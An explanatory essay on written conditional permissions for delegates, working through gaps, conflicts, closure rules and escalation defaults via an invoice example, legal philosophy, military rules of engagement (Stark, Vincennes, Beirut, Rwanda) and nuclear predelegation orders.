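# Conditional permissions for delegated decisions: triggers, default actions and escalation

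## What a conditional permission contains and how it leaves gaps

A conditional permission is a written authority to take a stated action when a stated condition holds. People write one when they want someone else to decide for them and cannot, or would rather not, be consulted each time. Armed forces write them for commanders, aviation authorities for pilots whose radio has failed, legislatures for bank regulators, and hospitals for ward nurses. More recently, firms have begun writing them for software agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools.

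The principal hands over a decision to the delegate, which may be a person, a military unit, an agency or a software agent. Much the same problems arise in every case. An event may occur that the author did not foresee, two instructions may apply at once, the delegate may be unable to tell whether the condition holds, or the delegate may ask and get no reply. Legal philosophers have debated most of these problems since the early 1900s as "gaps in the law", and their tools apply to more ordinary documents with very little change.

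### The parts of a written permission

Take the owner of a small firm who leaves the invoices to an assistant. She is the principal and he is the delegate. Her note has three rules:

1. If an invoice is under $500 and we know the supplier, pay it.
2. If it is for $500 or more and you can reach me, ask me.
3. If we do not know the supplier, do not pay.

Each rule has a trigger, the observable condition that brings it into force. In rule 1 the trigger is a small sum together with a known supplier. Each rule also has an action, which is to pay, ask, or leave the bill unpaid. A fuller note would have four more parts. Limits bound the action even when the trigger holds, for instance "no more than $3,000 in any week". Without a limit, ten invoices of $490 from the same supplier would all be paid. An escalation path states whom the delegate must ask, by what means, and what happens if that person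 does not reply. The owner has written only "ask me". An expiry date ends the authority, and since she gave none, the assistant could still be paying bills under this note in two years. The default action, which the note also lacks, is what the delegate does when no rule applies or no answer comes.

### Counting the cases

The note would probably look good enough to most readers. In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentinian legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin worked out a way to check for gaps. Their example, as Navarro and Rodríguez (2014) retell it in *Legal Indeterminacy*, comes from Argentinian property law and concerns when someone must give back land he got from a person who did not own it.

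The first step in the method is to choose the properties that will matter, each of which a case either has or lacks. For the land, they are whether the person who acquired it acted in good faith, whether the person who passed it on did, and whether the transfer was for value. For the invoices, they are whether the sum is under $500, whether the supplier is known and whether the owner can be reached. Each full combination of yes and no answers is an "elementary case". With *n* properties there are 2ⁿ elementary cases, so three properties give 8, four give 16 and ten give 1,024.

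The eight elementary cases are kinds of invoice, not actual invoices. Navarro rightly stresses this distinction in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006). Each actual invoice falls into exactly one elementary case, so a note with an answer for all eight has an answer for every invoice.

In Rodríguez's short version of the definition, a gap is a case that the system of rules connects with no solution. A conflict is a case that the rules connect with two incompatible solutions. The owner's note contains one gap and one conflict.

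| Under $500? | Known supplier? | Owner reachable? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Pay |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | Do not pay |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | Do not pay |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Ask |
| No | Yes | No | None | **Gap** |
| No | No | Yes | 2 and 3 | **Conflict:** ask, or do not pay |
| No | No | No | 3 | Do not pay |

Six cases have a single answer. The gap is a $900 bill from the firm's regular printer that arrives while the owner is on a plane, which is an ordinary event. The conflict is a $900 bill from a stranger that arrives while she is at her desk. Rules 2 and 3 are compatible in that case only if rule 3 means "do not pay yet", so that the assistant can hold the money back while he asks her. If it means "do not pay at all", he should reject the bill without calling her, because she has already decided.

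Rule 1 covers two of the eight cases, rule 2 covers two and rule 3 covers four. These counts add up to eight, but the note still leaves one case uncovered because rules 2 and 3 both cover one of the others. This is hard to see without drawing up the table.

*Legal Gaps* (Chiassoni 2021) shows the same two faults with only two tax rules: citizens must pay income tax, and farmers must not pay it. A citizen who farms falls under both rules, and a foreigner who does not farm falls under neither. But the foreigner's case is a gap only if somebody has decided that the tax rules should cover people who are neither citizens nor farmers. Likewise, the owner's note has no rule on parking fines, and nobody would call that a gap. The number of gaps therefore depends on an earlier decision about what the document is for.

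A well-known objection comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules could settle everything in advance only if the world had a finite number of features and we knew them all, which is not the case. Navarro, following Alchourrón and Bulygin, answers that an author does not need to foresee every event, because choosing the relevant properties and settling every combination of them makes all other circumstances irrelevant.

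The answer is logically sound, but it helps less than one might hope. Suppose the printer sends the same $300 bill twice. Rule 1 applies both times, so the assistant pays twice. The table covers this case, but the owner left out the property "already paid". Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an axiological gap, meaning that the rules supply a solution, but a bad one, because they miss a distinction that ought to count. Counting cases won't reveal the gap, since the count includes only the properties the owner thought of. Chiassoni points out that the repair takes two steps. Once the owner narrows rule 1 to bills "not already paid", the duplicate falls under no rule, and she has to write another one for it. The added property also increases her table from 8 rows to 16, which is part of the burden of writing more rules.

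### What a default can fix, and what it cannot

While the owner is on her plane, the assistant can argue for or against paying the printer's $900 bill. Rule 1 lets him pay a supplier the firm knows, and the printer is no less trustworthy when the bill is $900, so by analogy he should pay. He can also argue that the owner mentioned small sums because she meant only small sums, so he should not pay. According to Chiassoni, the Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio held that the mark of a genuine gap is that it can be filled in two opposite ways and no further rule determines which to choose.

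A default action is what the delegate does when no rule applies. The instruction "If no rule applies, do not pay, and leave the bill on my desk" closes the gap. "If no rule applies, ask me" would not, because this gap arises only when the person who gave the permission can't be reached.

A closure rule settles every unlisted case at once. It can take either of two opposite forms, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" or "whatever is not forbidden is permitted". If paying the printer is an unlisted case, the first form forbids the assistant to pay him and the second allows it. Navarro (2018) states in *The Uncertain Limits of Law* that a system with a closure rule is necessarily complete, while a system without one is complete only if its author happens to have covered every case.

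The legal historian Tony Honoré complained that rules of this sort would produce a "complete but inflexible system". Navarro doubts this about courts, since judges may have the power to change the law as well as apply it. An assistant with a note cannot change his instructions, so he must leave the printer unpaid even if the printer then stops work on the firm's catalogue. The complaint therefore applies more strongly to delegations than to legal systems.

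The closure rule needs to be written down, because the owner's not forbidding a $900 payment to a known supplier doesn't establish that the assistant may make it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued roughly the opposite about law, saying that it has no gaps where it is silent: if there is no conclusive legal reason against an action, the law permits it. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, replies that if "permitted" only means "not forbidden", the closure rule becomes "an action is not forbidden if and only if it is not forbidden", which is true but settles no case. Bulygin (2002) similarly replied to Raz that whether a legal system is complete is an empirical question, which logic alone cannot answer.

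The reply seems right. Logicians distinguish a weak permission, where no rule forbids an action, from a strong one, where a rule allows it. The assistant has a weak permission both to pay the $900 and not to pay it, which doesn't help him decide. If he pays and the owner asks who authorised it, he can't point to any authorisation. A closure rule is useful to him only if it is an actual instruction from someone entitled to give it.

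A default doesn't help with the stranger's $900 bill, because it applies only when no rule does, and here two rules apply. The assistant needs to know which one takes priority. He refuses the bill if rule 3 outranks rule 2, and asks the owner if rule 2 outranks rule 3. The owner could also narrow rule 2 to known suppliers, which has the same effect as ranking rule 3 first. If she does neither, the assistant has to rank her instructions himself, a decision she never delegated to him.

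### When the delegate cannot tell which case it is

So far the assistant has always known which row of the table applied. Alchourrón and Bulygin describe two ways in which he might not. In a gap of knowledge, he lacks a fact, for example because the owner has taken the laptop that holds the list of suppliers. In a gap of recognition, he has all the facts, but a word in the rules is vague. For example, a regular supplier has merged with another company and now bills under a new name from a new bank account, and he cannot tell whether it still counts as a known supplier. In both situations the rules contain an answer for the invoice, but he cannot work out which answer it is.

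Lawyers usually deal with missing facts (gaps of knowledge) by presumption, as in the old maxim, cited by Chiassoni, that the defendant wins if the claimant proves nothing. They usually deal with vague words (gaps of recognition) by defining them more sharply. Navarro thinks that Alchourrón and Bulygin have no good reason to separate the two kinds of gap. They treat vagueness as a kind of ignorance, as if "known supplier" had a precise boundary and we did not know where it ran, which makes a gap of recognition a kind of gap of knowledge.

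Whatever the truth about vagueness, a delegate has some reason to side with Navarro, because the presumption "If in doubt, treat the supplier as unknown" covers the missing laptop and the merged company equally well. Chiassoni comes close to this view when he traces gaps of recognition to the lack of a default for reading a vague term broadly or narrowly. "Recognition gap" can therefore describe both cases, since the rules cover each in words but the delegate cannot tell whether the trigger holds. Defining "known" still has an advantage, because under the presumption alone the merged company goes unpaid every month until somebody decides what the word means.

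The owner could have avoided most of her table by writing a standard, such as "pay whatever a careful owner would pay". A rule fixes in advance which facts decide the matter, and the delegate only has to find out whether they hold. A standard names a quality or an aim, such as care, reasonableness or good faith, and the delegate has to work out each time which facts count and how much. "Under $500" belongs to a rule and "a reasonable amount" to a standard, while "known supplier" is somewhere between them. Standards leave few gaps in coverage because their wording applies to every invoice, but they leave many recognition gaps. Two careful people can disagree about the same bill, and the owner may learn that she disagrees with the delegate only after the money has gone. Hart thought there were good reasons not to want general rules that settle every future case in advance.

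### An owner who does not answer

The table does not show the gap that arises when the owner is asked for a decision and does not reply. Suppose the printer's $900 bill arrives while she is at her desk. The assistant messages her, as rule 2 requires, but she does not answer. He has followed the only rule that applies, and the bill is still unresolved. This row appears as settled in the table, although "ask" only passes the decision back to the owner.

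The assistant could treat the owner as unreachable, but that would move him from the row marked "ask" to the row below it, which is the gap. The owner can't simply add "has replied" as a fourth property, because the method assumes, as Navarro notes, that the properties are logically independent. A reply depends on a question, and under the owner's note the assistant asks only in some cases. He also has to act before he knows whether a reply will come.

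The fix is to give the escalation path its own deadline and default. The owner might write: "If I have not answered by noon the next working day, ring my business partner. If you cannot get her by five, do not pay, and tell the supplier why." She could instead write that silence means yes, if wrongly withholding a payment would be worse for her than wrongly making one. Without a stated default, the assistant has to guess whether her silence means she agrees, refuses, or has not yet read the message.

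## Military rules of engagement, and the draft that headquarters never answered

Rules of engagement are the conditional permissions under which armed forces use force. A government approves them, commanders pass them down and add to them, and a sentry may carry a summary on a card. They can also set how close a ship may sail to another country's coast or whether a patrol may search people.

Most real rules of engagement are secret, but two long texts are public. One is the Standing Rules of Engagement for US forces, dated June 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with heavy deletions after a freedom-of-information request. US Army lawyers still treated that edition as current in their 2020 handbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement*. The other is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a menu of ready-made rules that any country can adapt. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009)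 wrote it because officers came to international courses knowing either very little about the subject or only their own country's secret rules, which they could not show each other.

### Self-defence as the default action

Under the US rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit. Mission orders do not need to grant this and may not remove it, so a commander can fall back on self-defence when no other rule covers the situation. The guarantee applies to the unit as a whole, so a commander may limit how individual members defend themselves, for instance by telling them to hold fire until ordered.

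Either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers self-defence. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. It includes force used directly to stop US forces from doing their job. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against the same people and things. Commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time". Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

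Once either trigger holds, the unit may use force for as long as the act or the intent continues. It should warn the other side first if there is time. It may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than a decisive response requires.

A hostile act is usually easy to recognise. The recognition gap lies in hostile intent, because the delegate has to infer what someone else is about to do. Both texts address that gap with examples or indicators rather than a definition. The US rules give examples, most of them now blacked out, and state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Cole and colleagues require both a capability and an intention, and list seven indicators, including aiming weapons, flying an attack profile, closing to within weapon range, and illuminating a target with radar or a laser.

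The handbook also suggests testing a suspicious ship or aircraft by calling it, warning it, changing course to see whether it follows, firing warning shots, or illuminating it with fire-control radar. But the handbook also lists radar illumination as a hostile indicator, so two nervous captains who had both read it could each mistake the other's test for the start of an attack.

A government can remove the need to judge intent by declaring a force hostile. US units may then attack the force's members on sight, unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. As the Army's lawyers put it, the basis for firing shifts "from conduct to status". The delegate still has to identify who belongs to the force. Only certain authorities may make the declaration, and the Department of Defense deleted the paragraph that names them.

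### How a commander gets more authority

For anything beyond self-defence, US commanders adjust the standing rules with numbered "supplemental measures". The number shows who may approve each one.

| Measure | Who may approve it | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The Secretary of Defense, or in some cases the President | Permits an action that the rules otherwise withhold |
| 100–199 | A combatant commander, who runs a region or a function such as transport | Permits an action that the rules otherwise withhold |
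| 200–699 | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | Restricts an action that the rules otherwise allow |

Any commander can therefore tighten the rules for subordinates, but permission to do more has to come from above. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must tell the Secretary as soon as practicable. Otherwise, a cautious officer in the middle of the chain of command could reduce the troops' powers without the Secretary knowing.

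To request more authority, a commander sends a numbered message up the chain. In the US document's example, a task force asks for measure 110, the use of riot control agents including cayenne pepper spray, because of a high rate of crime around its base. In the handbook's sample messages, a naval force is enforcing UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo harass the force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its coastal waters. The commander asks for two new rules, one to permit deadly force against anyone who interferes with the mission and one to permit entry into Bravo's waters. Each request must explain why the force needs the rule and what will happen without it. The superior grants the first request and refuses the second, because the UN Secretary-General is about to try diplomacy.

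The reply then repeats every rule still in force, so a ship needs to keep only the latest message. This is a sensible precaution, but the specimen reply also shows how easily such messages go wrong. Its opening paragraph authorises rule 20 C, which the force already had, instead of 20 D, which the commander asked for and the reply grants further down.

Neither specimen request has a line for when the commander needs an answer or what to do if none comes. The US document tells staffs to keep a "timely, efficient" process for handling requests but sets no deadline. In one special case, it does provide a default while a question is being escalated, which the invoice note lacked. When US troops serve under a multinational command whose rules seem to clash with their own right of self-defence, the question goes up the US chain of command, and the troops continue under US rules until someone answers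 it.

### One smuggler under two closure rules

The two texts treat unlisted actions in opposite ways. The US rules are "permissive in nature", so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless an approved measure restricts it or it needs approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander. Cole and colleagues take the restrictive approach usually associated with NATO's lists. If the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority to use it except in self-defence. The main exception is that ships and aircraft keep their ordinary freedom to move through international waters and airspace.

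Suppose a frigate is enforcing sanctions and a smuggler's boat ignores radio calls and then warning shots. The captain wants to fire into the boat's engine, which navies call disabling fire, but her orders do not mention it.

Under the US rules, the Secretary of Defense must already have approved the interception operation, since nobody else in the department can. The captain then checks whether any measure restricts disabling fire or reserves it for a superior. The published text is too heavily redacted to show whether such a measure exists, but she would have the full version. If she finds none and the shot is lawful, she can fire.

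Under the handbook, she checks whether her rules permit the shot. Suppose her list contains rule 20 A, which permits non-deadly force to accomplish the mission, and rule 23 C, which permits warning shots, but nothing from series 24, which covers disabling fire. She has to hold her fire and send a request. She could argue that a shot at an engine is non-deadly force and so falls under 20 A, but the handbook requires a commander who finds the rules unclear to seek clarification immediately, so she would still have to message headquarters. By the time the answer arrives, the boat may be in another country's waters.

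If a man on the boat now points a rocket launcher at the frigate, the difference between the systems mostly disappears. Both let her fire in self-defence if she reasonably thinks he is about to attack.

The closure rules also produce opposite mistakes when a message doesn't arrive. A captain under the US rules may fire despite a new restriction from her superiors, while a captain under the handbook will hold back despite having been granted new permission.

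The 2005 document uses the permissive form for operations abroad, but not for troops on duty inside the United States. A second set of rules covers those troops and reverses the closure rule, so weapons and tactics that the rules do not approve need the Secretary's approval.

A restrictive list forbids anything its author accidentally leaves out. The handbook partly deals with this by making some subjects compulsory. Every set of rules must include entries on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of other people, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if those entries are prohibitions. Missions beyond self-defence also need an entry on using force to accomplish the mission, and armed conflicts need entries on targets and neutrals. The author may still make bad choices about these subjects but can't overlook them. This is a modest version of the table of cases that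 Alchourrón and Bulygin recommended, with the most dangerous cases listed in advance.

### *Stark* and *Vincennes*

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its pilots had attacked ships that traded with Iran for years but had not hit an American warship. The *Stark*'s crew knew the aircraft was approaching, but they radioed it late, got no answer and never fired.

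The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules were sufficient for the ship to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself without waiting to be hit. It blamed the captain and his watch officers, who had the authority to act but did not recognise that the situation met the trigger in the rules. They missed it because approaching Iraqi jets had always been a threat to others.

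The Pentagon revised the Gulf rules anyway. According to Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the new version clarified commanders' authority to act when another force showed hostile intent. It stressed that they could respond before being shot at and that they were unambiguously responsible for protecting their ships and crews.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, but heard no reply. They came to believe it was descending towards them, although the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing the whole time. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

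Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted within the rules of engagement, given what his officers were telling him. It attributed much of the error to stress and to the crew's unconscious distortion of the data. Crowe endorsed the report and put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. So official inquiries cleared the rules after this crew fired on civilians, as they had after an earlier crew failed to fire.

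We can't tell from two incidents whether the revision was responsible for the second disaster. The ships, captains and circumstances differed, and the *Vincennes* was already in a gunfight. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was tracking the same airliner under the same rules, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that the airliner was not a threat, so the rules evidently did not compel anyone to fire.

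But the inquiries' verdict is also a little too easy on the rules. A trigger that depends on intent will produce both missed attacks and false alarms, and telling captains that they need not wait to be shot at lowers the amount of evidence they will demand without improving that evidence. If the rules permit both the *Sides* captain's judgement and that of the *Vincennes* captain, we learn very little about whether the rules were good from a finding that a captain followed them.

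The 2005 edition at least lists reasons air defenders might misjudge an aircraft. Before using force against one in self-defence, they should consider how hard it is to identify, whether civilian traffic is present, and whether its crew might be in distress, lost, or not in control of the plane. When feasible, they should intercept an unidentified aircraft to inspect it visually, though a cruiser's crew with a few minutes to decide may not be able to do that.

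### Two cards in Beirut

In Beirut in 1983, US Marines guarded two sites under different rules. After a vehicle bomb destroyed the American embassy in April, the Marines protecting its replacement received a blue card with new rules, which treated an attempt by a vehicle or a person to break through a barrier as a hostile act. This was a good trigger because a sentry can see a truck hit a barrier without having to guess the driver's intent.

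The Marines at Beirut airport, a few miles away, kept the older white card, written for peacekeepers who expected most people around them to be friendly. Under it, they could not put a round in the chamber unless an officer ordered it or they had to act in immediate self-defence. Sentries at the headquarters building did not even have magazines in their rifles, because their commander feared accidental shootings. They had only seconds to load when a truck crashed through the perimeter on 23 October and its driver set off a bomb that killed 241 American servicemen.

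The Defense Department's commission of inquiry, under Admiral Robert Long, found that the Marines' commander had never received a single set of rules with specific guidance against vehicle bombs, and that the existing rules had contributed to a mindset that left the force less ready for terrorists. It did not treat the white card as the main cause. It also blamed officers up the chain of command for failing to correct poor security, and local commanders for putting about 350 people in one building. The commission judged that the bomb was so large that it would have caused major damage and significant casualties even if it had exploded on the road outside.

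So the blue card might not have saved the building. But the principal had found the missing case six months earlier, written a workable rule for it, and given the rule to only some of the delegates who faced the same danger.

### Four armies and a shepherd

In Afghanistan, allied soldiers interpreted "hostile intent" very differently. Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) compares American, British, French and German practice, drawing on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. One French commander described a convoy leaving its base while a shepherd talked on his phone, evidently reporting its position. The commander called that a clear hostile act and asked whether you could "just kill the guy". He said he would not have ordered it but that many other international troops would have fired.

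A former senior US commander was less hesitant about another case, in which soldiers raid a house at night and a woman inside shines a light at them as they come through the door. He considered that hostile intent because she was showing the enemy where the soldiers were, and because he couldn't tell a man from a woman through night-vision goggles. In Helmand, a British journalist watched US soldiers shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, a container that Afghans used for water and insurgents used for bombs. The man turned out to have no weapon or bomb-making materials. The soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, also on grounds of hostile intent, and their superiors refused.

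Part of the difference came from which rules made hostile intent a trigger for using force. US troops could act on it in self-defence, the default permission that nobody can withdraw. Most European countries base a soldier's self-defence on domestic law, which is much narrower, so their troops often needed a separate permission to act on hostile intent. In Afghanistan that permission was frequently unavailable. Many of these troops also held back because they feared prosecution at home.

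Gaston reports that both broad and narrow rules can put people at risk. An investigator told her that the American use of self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, and US military studies had similar findings. A British soldier thought that narrow rules meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Narrow rules can also endanger civilians. In the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014, according to a human rights investigator, armed gangs taunted French soldiers because they knew that the rules would stop the soldiers from intervening.

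The interviews don't measure how often each army fired on a mistaken reading, and most of the speakers are anonymous. But they show that experienced officers, given the same facts, disagreed about whether the trigger had been met. Gaston also found that armies in Afghanistan gradually dropped some of the broadest readings as they gained experience. This clarified some of what the text had left undefined, but Afghan civilians suffered much of the harm while the armies were learning.

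### Dallaire's paragraph 17

The delegates in all these cases had approved rules, but Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeeping force in Rwanda, was not sure that his had been approved. The force, known as UNAMIR, began work in October 1993 to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a rebel army. On 23 November Dallaire sent draft rules of engagement to UN headquarters in New York for approval.

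Most of the draft dealt with self-defence, which it defined broadly enough to include resisting attempts to stop the force from doing its work. Human Rights Watch's *Ignoring Genocide* reports that paragraph 17 also put UNAMIR under a moral and legal duty to stop crimes with an ethnic or political motive by "all available means", and committed the force to act against any crime against humanity. Dallaire had anticipated the kind of crisis that followed and made intervention a duty. Rule 12 D of the later Sanremo menu only permits force to prevent serious crimes, and whoever drafts the rules must specify which persons it protects.

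Headquarters never formally replied. The independent inquiry's report, published six years later (United Nations, 1999), has a separate heading in its conclusions for "confusion over the rules of engagement". Dallaire had taken the silence as approval and considered the rules to be in effect, which the inquiry thought reasonable. Maurice Baril, the UN's military adviser at the time, told the inquiry that headquarters had thought well of the draft but had no procedure for formally approving such documents.

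The messages that headquarters did send discouraged the use of force. In January 1994 Dallaire reported that an informant had told him of hidden weapons, and he planned to seize them. Headquarters forbade the seizure as beyond the mandate. According to Human Rights Watch, it then repeatedly insisted on a narrow reading of what the force might do, and Dallaire repeatedly ordered his troops to negotiate and avoid using force. At the end of March his commander in Kigali, the capital, reinforced those orders after two incidents in which peacekeepers had fired without justification. UNAMIR's written rules, which headquarters still hadn't answered, required force against certain crimes, but its instructions were to avoid force.

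The genocide began on the night of 6 April, after unknown attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane. Officers in Rwanda believed they needed new rules before they could use force more freely. The Belgians, who supplied the best troops in Kigali, asked New York for a broader interpretation. Headquarters replied that no change was necessary, because Dallaire had the authority to interpret the rules as the situation required. But at about the same time, Kofi Annan, then in charge of UN peacekeeping, told Belgium's ambassador that peacekeepers could not use armed force to save Belgians unless the peacekeepers themselves were under threat. The officers concluded that the restrictive line from January still applied.

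Human Rights Watch considers Annan's reading unjustifiably narrow because another paragraph of the rules allowed armed force when other lives were in danger. The wording seems to support this view. Iqbal Riza, the official who directed the Rwandan operation, later took nearly the opposite position from Annan's, saying that firing to prevent loss of life was within the broad rules for all peacekeeping operations and that "nobody would have blamed" the peacekeepers for doing so. But in April 1994, some of the Belgian troops thought the rules almost never allowed them to shoot, and many of the killers thought so too.

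A closure rule would have settled what headquarters' silence in November meant. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander whose request goes unanswered doesn't have the rule he asked for, so Dallaire would have known that paragraph 17 was not in force. If a draft took effect unless headquarters objected within, say, thirty days, the paragraph would have been in force by Christmas. Dallaire had neither rule, and the ambiguity suited headquarters, which could restrain him in January, tell him in April that he already had discretion, and say later that he could have used it.

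### Troops, supplies and will

Many people who have studied Rwanda think the wording of the rules was secondary. Ingvar Carlsson, the former Swedish prime minister who chaired the inquiry, told reporters that the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and of the commitment needed to prevent genocide. He said UNAMIR had been slow to set up and was short of troops and equipment (United Nations, *Rwanda*, 1999).

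Evidence about the force's supplies and troops supports him. Human Rights Watch reports that the force had food for less than two weeks, drinking water at some posts for a day or two, and fuel for two or three days. Ammunition and medical supplies were critically short. Often only one or two armoured vehicles worked, and there was no ambulance. The core of the force in Kigali was 440 Belgians and about 200 Ghanaians. The largest contingent, more than 900 soldiers from Bangladesh, was poorly trained and equipped. On 7 April the Bangladeshis refused to open the gate of their stadium to Belgian peacekeepers whom a hostile crowd had trapped outside, and redrafting paragraph 17 would not have prevented that refusal.

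The lack of will extended beyond New York. When Dallaire asked for the means to do more, his superiors told him that nobody in New York was interested. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April, his superiors ordered him not to risk further losses. The legal difficulty became much smaller once governments turned to evacuating their own citizens. On 7 April, the United States had decided that UNAMIR's mandate could not be broadened. The next day, it said there was "no need to change" the mandate for the evacuation, since it was broad enough "if interpreted flexibly". This is probably the best evidence against blaming the text, because powerful governments could read the same words more broadly when they wanted to.

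An answer in November might still have helped. Peacekeepers guarding politicians sometimes left almost as soon as twenty or thirty attackers arrived. At the house of Félicien Ngango, an opposition leader, they tried to negotiate, then accepted an offer to leave without the family. Soldiers killed the family soon afterwards. Some of those peacekeepers were outnumbered and could have done little. Others may have held back because they thought they weren't allowed to shoot, but nobody can now say how many were in each group.

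An honest reply would also have exposed the shortages, because headquarters could not easily have approved a duty to use "all available means" against mass killing without asking what means were available. If headquarters had refused, Dallaire and the governments that had sent him troops would have known, more than four months before the killing started, that the United Nations did not intend his force to stop it.

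## Weapons orders for when the chain of command cannot be reached

UN headquarters could have answered Dallaire but didn't. Some orders are written for a worse situation, in which the people who would normally decide are dead, cut off, or too far away to ask in time. President Dwight Eisenhower approved such orders for American nuclear commanders in the 1950s. British prime ministers write them by hand for submarine captains, and in 2012 the US Department of Defense wrote a similar rule for armed drones. Escalation is of little use in these situations because there may be nobody to escalate to.

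### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s Eisenhower approved instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend US territory from air attack without asking him first. William Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, writes that Eisenhower soon wanted instructions covering other attacks too. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower authorised guidelines for these new instructions. State Department and Pentagon officials then drafted the instructions, which run to 23 pages and carry revision dates from January 1959 to May 1960.

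A commander could act alone only if an attack of a listed kind had occurred and there was no time, or no way, to reach the president. The list included missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, air or missile attacks on a "major U.S. force", a major assault by "Sino-Soviet forces" on foreign territory occupied by a major U.S. force, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The drafters described these attacks at length so that nobody would answer a border skirmish with a nuclear weapon. A general in Germany who had lost his telephone lines would still have had to decide for himself what counted as "major".

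The authority went to a handful of senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. A draft of February 1957, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited them to the size and number of weapons and the military targets that were "necessary", and told them to report to the president immediately afterwards. The later instructions were "effective only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or whoever was acting for him. This condition is better than an expiry date because it ends the authority as soon as the reason for it has gone.

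Apart from the reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear attacks on US forces overseas from conventional ones. If Soviet tanks had overrun US forces in West Germany, the head of European Command could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO's plans already called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major war in Central Europe.

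The records show that he worried a good deal about misreading. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he admitted that the need for speed might require "greater delegation". Notes later published by the National Security Archive show that he did not want the authority passed down to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval. He tightened the drafts so that no officer could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the text. That was a sensible way to reduce the risk that commanders would misjudge when the orders applied, which more drafting would probably not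 have eliminated.

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought that the instructions were bound to leak and that allied governments would then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify he had shown them to nobody else.

The secret lasted until the early 1980s, and the Defense Department took nearly two more decades to release any details. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* that heavily censored files suggested Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had kept the instructions in effect. Its unnamed sources said some elements still existed in the late 1990s. When the government released the 1959 text in 2001, it withheld parts of it, apparently because a Pentagon representative objected that they related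 to war plans still in effect.

No commander ever used the authority. That is weak evidence that it was safe, since the attack that would have tested it never came.

### The letter in the safe

Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the captains of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. According to Forces News, the letters are identical and handwritten, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* reports that the letters are destroyed unopened when a prime minister leaves office. A British captain doesn't know whether he has any authority to fire until he opens the letter, whereas Eisenhower's commanders read their authority in advance and could have misjudged when to use it.

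As far as anyone outside government knows, the letter contains one of four instructions:

1. Retaliate.
2. Do not retaliate.
3. Use your own judgement.
4. Put yourself under American or Australian command, if you can.

The third leaves the whole decision to the captain, with no trigger or limits. The fourth gives him a new principal, which restores the escalation path if either country still has a government.

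Before opening the letter, the captain has to establish that Britain has been destroyed. *Letters of last resort*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, which is a copy of the Wikipedia article, states that the letter applies only if both the prime minister and a designated alternate are dead. It also states that in 1983, captains of Polaris submarines, the previous class, were to open a letter from the fleet's commander-in-chief if there had been an evident nuclear attack on Britain or if naval communications had stopped for four hours. Today's captains reportedly make a longer series of checks, including listening for various radio transmissions. The best-known check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

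Much of this is second-hand. The main public source is the historian Peter Hennessy, through his book *The Secret State* and a 2008 BBC documentary. Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) notes that he had very good access for the documentary and was on board a submarine for a launch drill. But a drill doesn't reveal what is in the letters, and accounts of them vary. Pollock, in *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, quotes a 2002 review of Hennessy's book that also lists four options: join the Americans, sail to Australia, destroy Moscow, or use one's own judgement. The review omits "do not retaliate" and gives the captain's test as whether Radio 4's *Today* programme is on the air. The broad outline is probably right, but the exact options and checks are uncertain.

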